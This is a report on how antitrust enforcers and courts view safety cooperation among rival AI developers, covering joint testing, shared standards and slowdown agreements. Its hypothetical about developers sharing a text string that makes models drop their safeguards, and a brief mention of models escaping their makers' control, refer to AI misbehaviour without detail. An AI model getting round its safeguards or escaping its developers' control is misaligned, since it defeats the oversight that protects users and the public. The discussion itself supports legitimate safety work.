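# What competition enforcers have said about safety as a reason for AI companies to cooperate

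## How antitrust law treats rivals who cooperate for safety

Antitrust law, usually called competition law in Europe, keeps companies competing with one another, partly by limiting what rivals may agree among themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the other companies that build the most capable AI systems are rivals. Some of the people who run or study these companies think the rivalry makes AI more dangerous, because a developer that stops to test a model carefully can fall behind one that doesn't. They want the companies to cooperate on safety, and the boldest version of this proposal is to slow down together. Since 2023, officials in the US, the EU and the UK have commented publicly on how far such cooperation may go.

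These officials work for competition enforcers, the public bodies that apply antitrust law. The US has two at the federal level, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. The EU has the European Commission, and the UK has the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA).

Safety cooperation is any joint activity that rival AI developers justify as a way to reduce harm from AI. The four kinds are sharing information about dangers, testing models jointly, setting common safety standards, and agreeing to delay or limit development (a "slowdown agreement"). Their legal risks differ so much that an enforcer's favorable remark about joint testing is no evidence that the enforcer would tolerate a slowdown agreement.

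### The legal tests

A buyer's main protection against a bad or overpriced product is the chance to go to another seller. Agreements between sellers weaken that protection, whatever the sellers intend. The FTC advises businesses that problems arise when competitors stop acting independently, or when working together lets them wield market power. It also accepts that rivals sometimes need to collaborate, and that much of the activity of trade associations, joint ventures and standard-setting groups is harmless or even good for competition. Courts and enforcers therefore need a way to tell harmful agreements from acceptable ones.

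In the US, courts start from section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which makes illegal every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, this would outlaw ordinary business contracts, since a supplier who promises its whole stock to one customer can't sell to others. The U.S. Supreme Court said in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) that the provision "cannot mean what it says", and judges have read it as a ban on unreasonable restraints, which they identify using two main tests.

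Under the per se rule, some agreements between rivals, such as those to fix prices, rig bids, or divide up markets, are illegal whatever their reasons or effects. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which means they study the particular business and weigh the agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition.

Despite its name, the rule of reason considers only a restraint's effects on competition. The Supreme Court has said that the rule "does not open the field of antitrust inquiry to any argument" that happens to be reasonable. The Court illustrated this with a 1711 English case in which a man sold his bakery and promised not to compete with the buyer in the same area for a limited time. The promise removed a competitor, but without such promises nobody would pay much for a bakery, so the restraint helped trade more than it hurt it. Other kinds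 of benefit, such as to public health or national security, have no obvious place in the test.

Section 1 covers only agreements, including unspoken ones, so it does not apply when a company decides on its own to hold back a product.

In the EU, Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that have as their "object or effect" the restriction of competition, including those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". Article 101(3) exempts an agreement that meets four conditions. The agreement must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress, and it must give consumers a fair share of the benefit. It must impose on the companies only restrictions that are indispensable to these aims, and it must not make it possible for them to eliminate competition for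 a substantial part of the products concerned. A prohibited agreement that does not meet all four conditions is void.

British law is worded almost the same as European law. The Chapter I prohibition, in Part I of the Competition Act 1998, repeats the European examples of banned agreements, including those that limit technical development. It offers an exemption on the same conditions, and the company claiming the exemption has to prove that it meets them. The law firm Clifford Chance (2023) describes the prohibition as closely modelled on Article 101 and says a company that breaches it risks a void agreement, substantial fines, and claims for damages from those it harmed.

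On paper, European law leaves somewhat more room for a safety argument than US law does, because "technical progress" could plausibly include a safer product, whereas the American test is only about competition. It is hard to say how much more room there is. The European requirement that every restriction be indispensable is strict, and the requirement that real competition survive is difficult for any scheme that works only if all the leading developers join.

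### The engineers who banned bidding

In *Professional Engineers*, the defendants' entire defense was that competition endangers the public. The National Society of Professional Engineers had 69,000 members, about 12,000 of them consulting engineers. In July 1964 it adopted a section of its code of ethics that forbade members to compete on price for a job. A client had to choose an engineer by background and reputation before the two could discuss the fee. If a client insisted on comparing prices first, the engineer had to withdraw.

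The government sued in 1972. The Society admitted the essential facts and defended the ban on grounds of safety. It argued that designing a wasteful structure is cheaper and easier than designing an economical one, so engineers under pressure to bid low would do poorer work, and awarding contracts to the lowest bidder would endanger public health and safety. The trial court rejected this defence without deciding whether it was true. The question before the Supreme Court was whether the judge should at least have looked at the evidence.

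The Court held that he did not have to. The ban restrained trade on its face, and the safety argument hurt the Society's case because the ban could protect quality only by keeping prices up. The Court called justifying a restraint by the danger that competition poses to the public "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." Congress had decided that competition is good for quality and safety as well as for price, and judges may not reopen that decision even if the assumption is sometimes false. The Court also reasoned that cars, drugs, aircraft parts and countless other products can cause serious harm if badly made, so excusing agreements about all dangerous goods would amount to repealing the statute. An industry that thinks competition is unsuitable for it can take the argument to Congress, which had by then exempted farm cooperatives and insurance, among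 others.

All eight justices who took part agreed that the ban was illegal, but not all of them accepted the majority's reasoning. Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Rehnquist, thought the majority had gone further than it needed to. He worried that its reasoning could threaten useful professional rules that reduce competition a little, such as minimum standards of competence for a medical licence. He still found the engineers' rule far too broad, because it applied no matter how sophisticated the client was or how complete the information was.

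The usual argument for an AI slowdown agreement is that commercial pressure produces a "race to the bottom" on safety. The Society made much the same argument about bridges, which is awkward for anyone who favours such an agreement. There is a fair distinction between buyers, who can weigh safety against price for themselves, and the people an AI catastrophe would harm even though they never bought anything. But the Court also considered bystanders. It mentioned harm "to the public at large" and still refused to let manufacturers protect the public by agreeing not to compete.

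### The packed vote on plastic pipe

Ten years later the Court dealt with a safety standard. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body with more than 31,500 members, publishes the National Electrical Code, which many state and local governments adopt into law with little or no change. In 1980 the Code allowed steel conduit, the tubing that carries electrical wires through a building. A manufacturer of plastic conduit proposed that the Code allow its product too, and one of the Association's expert panels agreed. The proposal then needed a simple majority at the annual meeting.

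The U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) concerned a National Fire Protection Association vote on whether to allow plastic conduit in its electrical code. Allied Tube, the largest American producer of steel conduit, arranged with other steel interests to fill the meeting with new members who would vote no. They recruited 230 people, 155 of them through Allied Tube, including a sales director's wife, and paid more than $100,000 in fees and expenses. Group leaders directed the voters with walkie-talkies and hand signals. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. On appeal, the Association's board found that the steel group had circumvented the rules without breaking them, and let the result stand.

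A jury found Allied Tube liable under the rule of reason, even though it also found that the company had acted at least partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe. There were scientific grounds for that belief, since burning plastic conduit might give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire. The jury set damages at $3.8 million, which the law then triples.

The Supreme Court decided a narrower question than the jury had, which was whether Allied Tube was immune from antitrust liability. American law gives companies immunity when they jointly petition the government, even for a law that would hurt their competitors, and Allied Tube claimed that immunity because the Code was effectively law. The Court rejected the claim by seven votes to two. The Association was a private body, and its voters included people with a financial stake who had made the decision themselves rather than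 merely arguing for it before someone independent. The Court did not decide whether packing the vote violated the Sherman Act.

Three remarks in the opinion bear on AI developers. First, an agreement on a product standard is implicitly an agreement not to make or sell certain products, which is why standard-setting groups have long drawn antitrust scrutiny. Second, safety standards can still benefit competition if they rest on objective expert judgment and the procedure keeps members with a stake in the outcome from biasing it. Third, joint lobbying is lawful, so the steel companies could have campaigned together for a law against plastic conduit with full immunity. That immunity would not have covered an agreement to cut their output in order to spur lawmakers into acting, an example the Court gave.

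### One example, four agreements

Suppose that three developers, A, B and C, between them supply most of the market for advanced AI models. They start small.

Staff at A discover that a certain string of text makes their model drop its safeguards, and that the same string works on the models of B and C. A tells the other two. This carries less antitrust risk than anything else the three will do, because nobody has promised to sell less, charge more or wait. Each can repair its own model and go on competing. Companies already share information of this sort through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The risk grows if A's engineers also mention when the repaired model will launch or what it will cost, because rivals can use such information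 to compete less aggressively without ever agreeing to. A 2015 US cybersecurity law exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, sees some merit in the argument that this exemption covers safety research shared between AI companies, but he would prefer Congress to say so outright.

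Next, the three companies test one another's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, when each ran its own safety evaluations on the other's public models. Testing doesn't limit what anyone sells, so a US court would most likely apply the rule of reason. It also has a clear benefit, since outsiders catch faults that a developer's own staff miss. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a legal study, Nicholas Felstead (2025) thinks that most joint testing and incident sharing would survive a challenge. He also points to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a US statute that exempts contracts for joint research and testing from the per se rule and lets partners who notify the government limit any damages to the actual loss instead of three times that sum. The risk is still somewhat higher than with the shared flaw, because B has to see A's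 unreleased model to find dangers before release, and can work out a good deal about A's plans from it.

Under a common release standard, A, B and C agree that none of them will release a model until it has passed a fixed set of tests. *Allied Tube* applies because this is a promise not to sell something. Much depends on who wrote the tests. If independent experts wrote them by an open procedure, the standard resembles the kind that the Court praised. If the three companies wrote them, and passing costs more than a small newcomer can afford, the standard resembles the steel group's vote, and D, a fourth developer, has a grievance. The FTC draws a similar line in its advice on codes of ethics. It accepts reasonable codes designed to protect the public but objects to mandatory ones that stop members from competing on price or on terms of their own. It also matters whether the three companies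 merely publish the standard or punish those who ignore it, since joint enforcement of a private standard faces stricter scrutiny than agreement on one.

Finally, A, B and C are worried by the test results and agree that none of them will release a more capable model for six months.

The legal risk is much higher if three developers agree to delay releasing their new models than if they only test them jointly. US courts ordinarily condemn agreements between competitors to supply less than they otherwise would, known as output restrictions, under the per se rule. The delay leaves customers with none of the three new models they would have had to choose from, and its purpose is to free each developer from the fear that another will release first. The US research statute that protects joint testing doesn't protect the delay, because it excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution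 of a product. In Europe and the UK, the delay falls within the law's listed examples of anticompetitive agreements because it limits production and technical development.

The three developers might persuade a US judge to use the rule of reason. Courts have declined to apply the per se rule where they had little experience with a type of arrangement, or where the product could not exist without some restraint, as with the rules of a sports league. But this would help the developers less than it seems, because after *Professional Engineers*, a judge applying the rule of reason is supposed to weigh effects on competition, and preventing a disaster does not count as one. The developers would have to show that the delay made the market work better, for example by preserving the trust without which nobody would buy AI products. In Europe they could argue that the delay contributes to technical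 progress and that consumers share in the benefits. They would then have to explain why no milder restriction would do, and how competition survives when the companies that supply most of the market have all stopped releasing products.

The six months themselves are not what makes the delay illegal, as Felstead's comparison of four designs for a pause makes plain. He takes the designs from a 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett for pausing work on models that fail tests for dangerous capabilities:

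| Design of the pause | US antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure but with no promise to the others | Little, because there is no agreement |
| The developers sign a contract to pause when any of their models fails | Considerable, with per se condemnation likely |
| Each developer separately promises a shared outside auditor to pause when any developer's model fails | Still serious, though independent and objective tests give some argument for the rule of reason |
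| A law or regulation requires the pause | None for obeying it |

So A, B and C could each wait six months for their own reasons or because a statute required it, and they could lobby together for that statute. But a contract between them to wait would expose them to antitrust liability. OpenAI's charter contains a real commitment that comes close to such a contract. If a careful, safety-minded project comes close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting this project." OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but assisting the project would presumably require the other company's consent. Felstead concludes that the clause, once put into practice, might count as an agreement to restrict output. He adds that its trigger is so vague that the clause may never take effect.

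### What an official's remark can and cannot do

An enforcement official's praise for the six-month delay would not make it lawful. In the US, exemptions come from Congress, as the Supreme Court told the engineers, and state attorneys general and private parties can sue as well as the FTC and the Justice Department. Officials' remarks still indicate what their agency is likely to do, though how much they indicate depends partly on their form.

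Speeches, op-eds, testimony and joint statements do not bind an agency or a court. An official may bring a case that their own speech seemed to rule out, a successor may disagree with them, and a judge will follow the statute and precedent. A speech gives the speaker's view at the time, and FTC commissioners commonly add that the view is theirs and not the agency's. An op-ed has the same standing and more readers. Testimony to a legislature is more formal, and the agency may have approved the prepared text, but officials often improvise their answers to lawmakers' questions. A joint statement shows that several agencies agree, but its wording is usually broad.

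Formal guidance is a document in which an agency sets out how it will analyse a certain kind of conduct. The main American example for agreements between rivals was the Collaboration Guidelines, which the FTC and the Justice Department issued in 2000 and withdrew in December 2024. Guidance doesn't bind courts, but it publicly commits the agency to a method, so companies can plan around it and will notice when the agency withdraws it. Companies can also seek guidance on a specific project. Before starting, a company can describe the project to the Justice Department and ask for a "business review", a statement of how the Department would regard it. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. A, B and C could have asked about their joint testing before they began, and an answer would have been much more useful to them than a sympathetic paragraph in a speech.

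When officials talk about AI and collusion, they often mean algorithmic collusion, in which companies use software to coordinate prices. If a city's landlords all feed their rents into one pricing program and charge what it recommends, rents may rise as though the landlords had met and fixed them. Safety cooperation is instead between the companies that make AI, which agree on what to build and when to release it. Officials who warn against algorithmic collusion are therefore not addressing whether one AI company's safety staff may call another company to report a dangerous flaw.

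## Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, 2023 to 2024: no exemption for AI

Two appointees of President Biden ran American antitrust enforcement when ChatGPT and its competitors reached the public. Lina Khan, a legal scholar who became known as a student for her critique of Amazon, had chaired the FTC since June 2021. Jonathan Kanter headed the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. Both thought enforcers had been too timid for decades, and they often talked about AI.

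Khan's best-known line on the subject is that AI has "no exemption" from the law. She and Kanter were mostly talking about the power of the largest technology companies, which controlled chips, cloud computing and data and were investing heavily in AI startups, rather than about cooperation on safety. When they mentioned AI and collusion, they usually meant collusion through pricing software.

### Spring 2023: who controls the raw materials

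On March 27, 2023, the two agencies held an Enforcers Summit in Washington. The Department of Justice's *Spring 2023 Enforcers Summit* (2023) lists its subjects as merger guidelines and cooperation between agencies, but Khan and Kanter also discussed AI. According to Robertson's article for The Verge, *The US government is gearing up for an AI antitrust fight*, Khan said that enforcers must not let AI become "just another site for the big companies becoming bigger". She expected established companies to "start to panic" at a new technology and sometimes resort to anticompetitive tactics. Kanter said that AI is "inherently dependent on scale", which tends to create barriers to entry, or obstacles for new companies trying to challenge established ones.

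These warnings are about monopolization, the offense of gaining or keeping a monopoly by unfair means. A company can commit it alone, so the warnings don't directly apply to agreements between rivals on sharing information, testing, setting standards or slowing down.

A month later, at an online press event on April 25, Khan said more bluntly that "a handful of powerful firms today control the necessary raw materials," and listed data, cloud services and computing power (Fortune, 2023). She also promised to act against companies that used AI to deceive people or to compete unfairly. She was again talking about what large companies might do to smaller ones.

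Khan's fullest statement that year was a New York Times op-ed on May 3, *We Must Regulate A.I. Here’s How* (Khan, 2023). She compared the moment with the mid-2000s, when companies such as Facebook and Google offered free services and made their money by collecting personal data. In her view, public officials had let that happen and now had another chance to choose. AI tools were new, she wrote, but "they are not exempt from existing rules".

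Khan mentioned collusion twice in the op-ed. She warned that software for setting the price of anything from laundry detergent to bowling lanes can help sellers collude, a practice called algorithmic collusion. She then listed the problems in the AI sector that the FTC had the power to tackle, putting collusion first, ahead of monopolization and mergers. An agreement among AI developers to delay their models could count as collusion, but nothing in the surrounding text suggests she had one in mind.

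Khan also referred to "race-to-the-bottom business models," and supporters of a slowdown often use the phrase "race to the bottom" as well. She meant businesses that make their money from users' data, not developers that neglect safety, and she thought fair competition was part of the solution.

The International Center for Law & Economics' *Artificial Intelligence Meets Organic Folly* criticized Khan for never explaining the "here's how" in her op-ed's title, beyond telling enforcers to be vigilant. The criticism was about AI regulation in general, but it also applies to safety cooperation. Developers' lawyers could learn from the op-ed that antitrust law applied to AI, which they presumably already knew, but very little about what the law allowed.

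In a June 29 blog post, *Generative AI Raises Competition Concerns*, FTC staff explained that generative AI depends on certain inputs, such as chips and data, and that companies which control an input can use it to weaken competition. If AI then becomes essential to the rest of the economy, those companies become even more powerful. The staff were writing about access to inputs, which is a separate issue from cooperation on safety.

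### The voluntary commitments and the Frontier Model Forum

On July 21, 2023, the White House announced voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Among other things, they promised to tell one another about good safety practices and about ways malicious users get around a model's safeguards. Five days later, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, which was to identify good practices and support standardized safety tests.

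This was mainly information sharing, with a start on joint testing and common standards, and not an agreement to slow down. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary for the research organization GovAI, Ee and O'Brien pointed out that the companies had not even explained how safety test results would affect their decisions to release a model.

Ee and O'Brien also thought that the White House's support might calm fears about antitrust law. It may well have, since few companies would expect the government to sue them for doing what the president had just praised. But praise from the White House doesn't exempt companies from antitrust law, and neither does praise from an enforcer.

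Neither Khan nor Kanter gave a widely reported reaction to the commitments or to the Forum. One opportunity came at a 2024 conference at the University of Chicago, where the host asked both of them whether a few large companies were about to take over AI and what they could do about it. According to the transcript published by ProMarket (2024), they talked about data, bottlenecks and partnerships between large companies and startups. Khan said the FTC was examining some of those partnerships to make sure companies were not using them to avoid merger review. Neither mentioned the Forum, although it had existed for months and its founders were among the companies they were discussing.

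One outside comment gives some idea of how the agencies might have viewed these arrangements. The Fortune article *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members...* (Confino, 2023) presented the Forum as a trade organization that wanted to shape new rules. If that description is right, part of the Forum's work was legally very safe, because companies may lobby the government together.

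The other comment, the law firm Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*, concerned the FTC's second job, protecting consumers from deception. It argued that the FTC could enforce the promises that the companies had made to the White House. The FTC has brought hundreds of cases over statements in companies' privacy policies, and it could treat a broken AI commitment the same way. If so, it could in principle sue a developer for failing to share safety information as promised, and suing other developers for sharing that information would then look odd. This is only an inference from one law firm's opinion, but it is a reason to doubt that the FTC under Khan would have challenged the information sharing itself.

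### "No exemption", from Stanford to the bar association

By the end of 2023, enforcers had said repeatedly that AI had no exemption from the law. The law firm Morgan Lewis quoted the FTC as saying that there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books", which forbid collusion, among other things. The firm also noted that on November 21 the FTC had made it easier for its staff to issue civil investigative demands (compulsory requests for evidence) in AI cases.

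Khan put the idea more sharply at Stanford on November 2, when she said the FTC would make sure that "claims of innovation are not used as cover for lawbreaking" (quoted in *FTC's Lina Khan warns Big Tech over AI*, from SIEPR, the Stanford economic policy institute that hosted her). Of her remarks about AI, this is probably the easiest to extend to safety. She was worried about companies that break the law and cite a public benefit as their excuse, and an official who distrusts innovation as an excuse would probably distrust safety as one too. Still, her examples that day were excessive prices and coercive terms for cloud computing and chips, and her warning about claims used as cover doesn't rule out claims that are true.

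When asked in February 2024 what regulators could do about large companies' investments in AI firms, Khan compared such investors to companies that run essential services (Axios, 2024). She suggested that lawmakers consider structural separation, which means barring the owner of an essential service from also competing with the businesses that rely on it. Her answer was about ownership and access, and it has little to do with safety cooperation.

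Khan made her most direct statement about collusion on April 12, 2024, at the enforcers' roundtable that closes the American Bar Association's annual antitrust meeting in Washington. "There's no exemption from the laws prohibiting collusion," she said, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024), and she said the same of price fixing, monopolization and fraud. Hausfeld's *Updates from the American Bar Association's 72nd Antitrust Law Spring Meeting*, a law firm's account, describes Kanter on stage with her, along with the head of Mexico's competition authority and a representative of the US state attorneys general.

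Khan's sentence was a response to technology companies, which had been making their case that week to the enforcers and lawyers in town. Read without that context, it could frighten a company away from any contact with a rival. The fullest account of the companies' case is a Bloomberg report, published by Gulf News as *Antitrust enforcers concerned many promising AI startups depend heavily on tech giants*. At an event across the street, executives from Google, OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that AI could help to cure cancer and reduce poverty "if regulators would just get out of the way". Khan replied that the companies were trying to "dazzle" policymakers.

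In Bloomberg's account, nobody asked for permission to work with competitors on safety. OpenAI's antitrust lawyer, Haidee Schwartz, who had once worked at the FTC, argued that AI needed little intervention because it was already very competitive, with new models arriving every day and prices falling. A company that wanted a slowdown agreement would have had to argue that there was too much competition. So Khan was rejecting an argument for light regulation, and she mentioned the law against collusion as one of several that would still apply.

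At the same meeting, according to WilmerHale (2024), another law firm, Khan emphasized that antitrust law has no exemption for ESG, the environmental, social and governance goals that many companies adopt. Companies in one industry sometimes pursue such goals together, for instance by promising to cut emissions, and say they are doing so for the public good. That makes her remark much more relevant to safety cooperation than anything about chips or pricing software. If Khan would not give special treatment to rivals who cooperate for the sake of the climate, she probably would not have given it to rivals who agree to delay a model.

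### Kanter's workshop at Stanford

Kanter spoke on May 30, 2024, at a workshop on competition in AI held by the Antitrust Division and Stanford. In *Assistant Attorney General Jonathan Kanter Delivers Remarks at the Promoting Competition in Artificial Intelligence Workshop*, he acknowledged near the start "ongoing debates about how AI will impact safety and security". He then said that antitrust law exists to keep markets healthy and competitive, and that this was the day's subject, so he seems to have regarded safety as a matter for others.

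Kanter, like Khan, worried about dominance. He feared that companies that already had data and computing power could extend their control to AI, and that if too few of them were left to buy the work of writers, artists and journalists, they could pay very little for it. He argued that antitrust enforcement had made room for new companies and inventions before, citing the breakup of Standard Oil into 34 companies, the breakup of the Bell telephone system and the government's 2001 victory over Microsoft.

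The only collusion Kanter discussed was over prices. He said that setting prices with rivals is "concerted action whether or not an algorithm assists that collusion", and his footnote refers to a case about software for pricing hotel rooms. The passage gives no guidance on whether an AI developer could test a rival's model.

The rest of the workshop came closer to the question of cooperation on safety. SIEPR's *Promoting Competition in AI* (2024) lists collaboration in machine learning and AI standards among the topics. The Department of Justice's summary of the day, also titled *Promoting Competition in AI*, covers a panel on how to regulate AI, where Elham Tabassi of the National Institute of Standards and Technology recommended shared terms and testing methods. Shankar Ponnekanti, co-founder of TrustLab, wondered whether the government could help smaller companies collaborate so that they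 would have protections that a bigger company can afford. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, was doubtful about professional licensing in AI. She said that attempts at standards had not yet produced good measures of risk and that a license can keep competitors out.

On another panel, David George of Andreessen Horowitz warned that large technology companies were steering the debate about regulation toward "safety-ism", often in a blatant attempt at regulatory capture, in which an industry gets its regulators to serve its interests. His firm invests in startups, so he had his own interest in light rules. But his warning resembles Khan's remark about claims of innovation, except that the excuse he suspected was safety.

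The Department stated that the panelists' views were not necessarily those of the Antitrust Division, but the questions for further study that it added to the chapters are a better guide to its own interests. After a discussion of whether writers and musicians should license their work to AI companies jointly, it asked "what antitrust safeguards are needed". So the Division was willing to look for conditions that would make an arrangement among competitors acceptable. After the panel on regulation, it asked whether small businesses should get different treatment from large ones, and how standards and regulation could support innovation and competition. It did not ask what safeguards joint safety work would need, though that question would have fitted there too.

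In July 2024, Khan and Kanter joined their British and European counterparts in signing a statement on competition in AI, the FTC announced.

### Why they distrusted requests for relief

Khan explained the thinking behind "no exemption" most clearly after she left office. In a July 2026 interview, *Lina Khan on AI and More* (Krugman 2026), she said that firms in Washington "use new technological moments to argue that existing laws are invalid". The FTC had wanted to make clear that the laws still applied. When Krugman asked for a concrete case, she talked about copyright and AI companies that train their models on other people's work, and did not mention safety. Her op-ed shows why she thought the matter urgent. She wrote that officials had been too permissive when social media was new, and that by the time they understood what the companies were doing, a few of those companies were dominant.

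Her other premise was that concentrated power is harmful in itself, whatever it does to prices. At the Chicago conference she said that private power can undermine people's liberty much as unchecked government power can. On this view, a small business whose survival depends on one large platform's decisions is not really free, even if the platform treats it well. Kanter agreed and made the argument in terms of democracy. He also said emergency room doctors had told him that concentration in their field was making it harder to save lives.

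A slowdown agreement would look bad to anyone who holds these views, because it works only if the leading developers decide together what the public may have and when. That would give a handful of companies a great deal of power, and showing that they used it wisely would do little to answer the objection. Supporters of a slowdown can accept that this power is dangerous and still think AI systems that their makers cannot control are more dangerous. The two sides disagree largely about whether a few companies are more dangerous when they act together or when they race.

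In the late 1990s, the US government let Boeing buy McDonnell Douglas, its last American rival. Khan told Krugman that the lack of competition had probably played a role in the later failures of Boeing's aircraft, although she also blamed a change in the company's culture. If she is right, less competition can mean less safety. But Boeing still had a strong competitor in Europe's Airbus, and it rushed to develop the 737 MAX, two of which crashed, to compete with a new Airbus model. The example can therefore also support the argument that competition makes products less safe.

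When the host in Chicago asked Khan whether more competition would really stop social media companies from designing addictive products, she replied that antitrust is one set of tools among several, and mentioned the rules that governments have long applied to railroads and telecommunications. She also criticized earlier enforcers for arguing that gig drivers who organized were breaking antitrust law, when Congress had clearly meant to exempt labor organizing.

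That criticism helps explain what Khan meant by "no exemption." She meant that Congress had not written one for AI and that companies could not exempt themselves because they were new. She did not object to exemptions that Congress had written. A law that permitted certain kinds of safety cooperation, or that required every developer to pause, would be consistent with everything she said. She would probably have scrutinized who drafted it, since she told Krugman that the largest AI companies might use their access to the White House to get rules that favored them.

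### What the phrase left open

Ordinary competition law forbids some agreements between rivals and allows others, so telling AI companies they have "no exemption" from it does not help them work out whether an agreement they are planning is allowed.

The two officials' general views allow reasonable guesses about how they would have treated cooperation on safety. They would have had little reason to object if one developer warned another about a dangerous flaw. Joint testing might have worried them a little more, since both were wary of close ties between large companies and promising startups. They would have been suspicious of a common safety standard written by the largest developers, and very likely to oppose a slowdown agreement, given what Khan said about ESG. But a company's lawyers would have been relying on guesses, and in December 2024 the agencies also withdrew the Collaboration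 Guidelines.

Khan and Kanter wanted companies to be cautious. In Chicago, Khan called it "a huge win" that dealmakers now thought about antitrust risk from the first day, when a few years earlier they had considered it last, if at all. That caution makes sense for mergers, since the agencies were trying to discourage harmful deals, but it is less welcome when it leads a lawyer to advise against a legal safety project. Officials can reduce that risk by saying which projects are acceptable, but neither the April 2024 remark nor Kanter's Stanford speech did so.

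By late 2026, when AI companies were asking for an exemption, commentators on both sides were trying to fill this gap. In its forum *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked contributors whether existing law was already enough to separate genuine safety cooperation from other cooperation, or whether companies needed clearer guidance from the agencies. Miller argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing legal routes leave developers more room for collective safety work than people assume. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) agreed with Khan that AI companies should not get an exemption and called the request a ruse, but they also set out how companies should conduct safety talks.

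Khan and Kanter were speaking at conferences, which are poorly suited to defining lawful cooperation, and they were usually answering other questions. Developers with a specific plan could still have asked either agency for advice on it.

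## The joint statements of July and October 2024

In 2024 the American, European and British enforcers agreed on two texts about AI. Khan and Kanter signed the first, a joint statement, in July with their counterparts from Brussels and London. The second was an October communiqué from the competition authorities of the G7, a group of seven large democracies in which the EU also takes part. Several agencies had to accept each text before it was published, so the wording is better evidence of what they meant than an answer given at a conference.

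### What the four enforcers signed

On July 23, 2024, Khan and Kanter published the *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products* (2024) with Margrethe Vestager, the European Commission's competition chief, and Sarah Cardell, chief executive of the CMA. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which companies build other products.) The CMA lists the statement under "Guidance" on its website, but the statement contains no method for judging any particular agreement. The four promised to watch for the same dangers, but each could still decide differently about the same company. They wrote that their legal powers differ and that their decisions would remain "sovereign and independent", and the FTC repeated the point on behalf of the US in its press release.

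They named three risks. The first was that a few companies would control the specialized chips, computing power, large amounts of data and technical experts needed to build a foundation model. Those companies could then exploit bottlenecks and have "outsized influence over the future development of these tools". The second was that large technology companies would use their existing power, for instance over the channels through which software reaches users, to protect themselves against AI or extend their dominance into it.

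The third risk was "arrangements involving key players", by which the enforcers meant partnerships, investments and "other connections between firms" that develop generative AI. Taken literally, that includes safety cooperation through the Frontier Model Forum, which was then about a year old. But the harm they described was a major company using a partnership or an investment to weaken or absorb a possible challenger. The CMA (2024) told journalists that signing the statement did not alter its merger reviews of AI partnerships, and pointed them to its cases on Microsoft and OpenAI, Microsoft and Inflection, and Amazon and Anthropic. Those cases concerned deals between a very large company and a startup, which bear little resemblance to safety staff sharing information.

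The enforcers also set out three principles: fair dealing, interoperability and choice. Fair dealing means that companies with market power should not try to shut others out. Interoperability means that AI products from different companies should work together. Choice means that customers should be able to pick among the varied products and business models that competition produces, without getting locked in to one supplier.

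The enforcers were not writing about safety cooperation, but some of what they wrote applies to it. A developer that warns its rivals about a flaw violates none of the three principles. An agreement to slow development plainly conflicts with the principle of choice, and it depends on the same influence over AI's future that the enforcers feared when they described the first risk.

### The passages on consumers and on security

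The July statement discusses consumer protection rather than safety. The enforcers wrote that AI can "turbocharge" deceptive and unfair practices. They worried that companies that train models on people's data deceptively or unfairly can undermine privacy, security and autonomy, and that a model trained on business customers' data might expose those customers' commercial secrets. They also wanted consumers to know, where relevant, when and how a product uses AI. The CMA, the Justice Department and the FTC promised to be vigilant about these issues. The European Commission did not join them, since the signatories listed only the other three as having consumer protection authority.

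These harms are real, but developers who propose to slow down are usually worried about others, such as a model that helps someone attack a power grid or one that escapes its maker's control. The signatories left room for such cases by referring generally to AI that companies develop or use in ways that harm consumers, entrepreneurs or "other market participants", though they still described the people harmed as participants in a market.

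The enforcers came closest to addressing a safety justification in one sentence on interoperability: "Any claims that interoperability requires sacrifices to privacy and security will be closely scrutinized." If a developer refused to let a competitor's product connect to its model and gave security as the reason, the enforcers would want proof. They did not say they would reject that reason, and a developer that closes its system is doing roughly the opposite of cooperating. Still, the sentence shows that they expected some companies to use security as a pretext, and they are unlikely to have been more trusting if the same companies had cited it to explain a joint delay.

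### Which kind of collusion they meant

The July statement's one passage on collusion is about the use of algorithms. The enforcers warned that algorithms can help competitors fix prices, exchange sensitive commercial information, or collude on "other terms or business strategies". An AI developer who read this quickly could be alarmed, because when to release a model is surely a business strategy. A slowdown agreement would be an obvious example if the warning were about what AI developers may do.

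However, the passage begins with algorithms. The enforcers were describing software as the means by which competitors in any trade collude. They put the passage after their discussion of the companies that build AI, in a separate part about risks that arise where "AI is deployed in markets". There they also warned that algorithms may help a company to discriminate unfairly on price, and they closed that part with a promise to monitor AI "beyond generative AI". All this suggests that the passage is about algorithmic collusion, which would not include an agreement to wait six months that the heads of three AI companies made in person.

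Reporters understood it that way at the time. Law360, a legal news service, linked the passage to existing cases and investigations over pricing software in food, hotels and health insurance. It also noted that the FTC had opened a study on the same day of technology that lets companies adjust prices, potentially for each consumer.

The phrase "other terms or business strategies" is the best argument for a wider meaning. It extends the passage from prices to anything rivals might coordinate, but only if they do so by software. An agreement the passage doesn't cover can still be illegal.

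### The G7 communiqué

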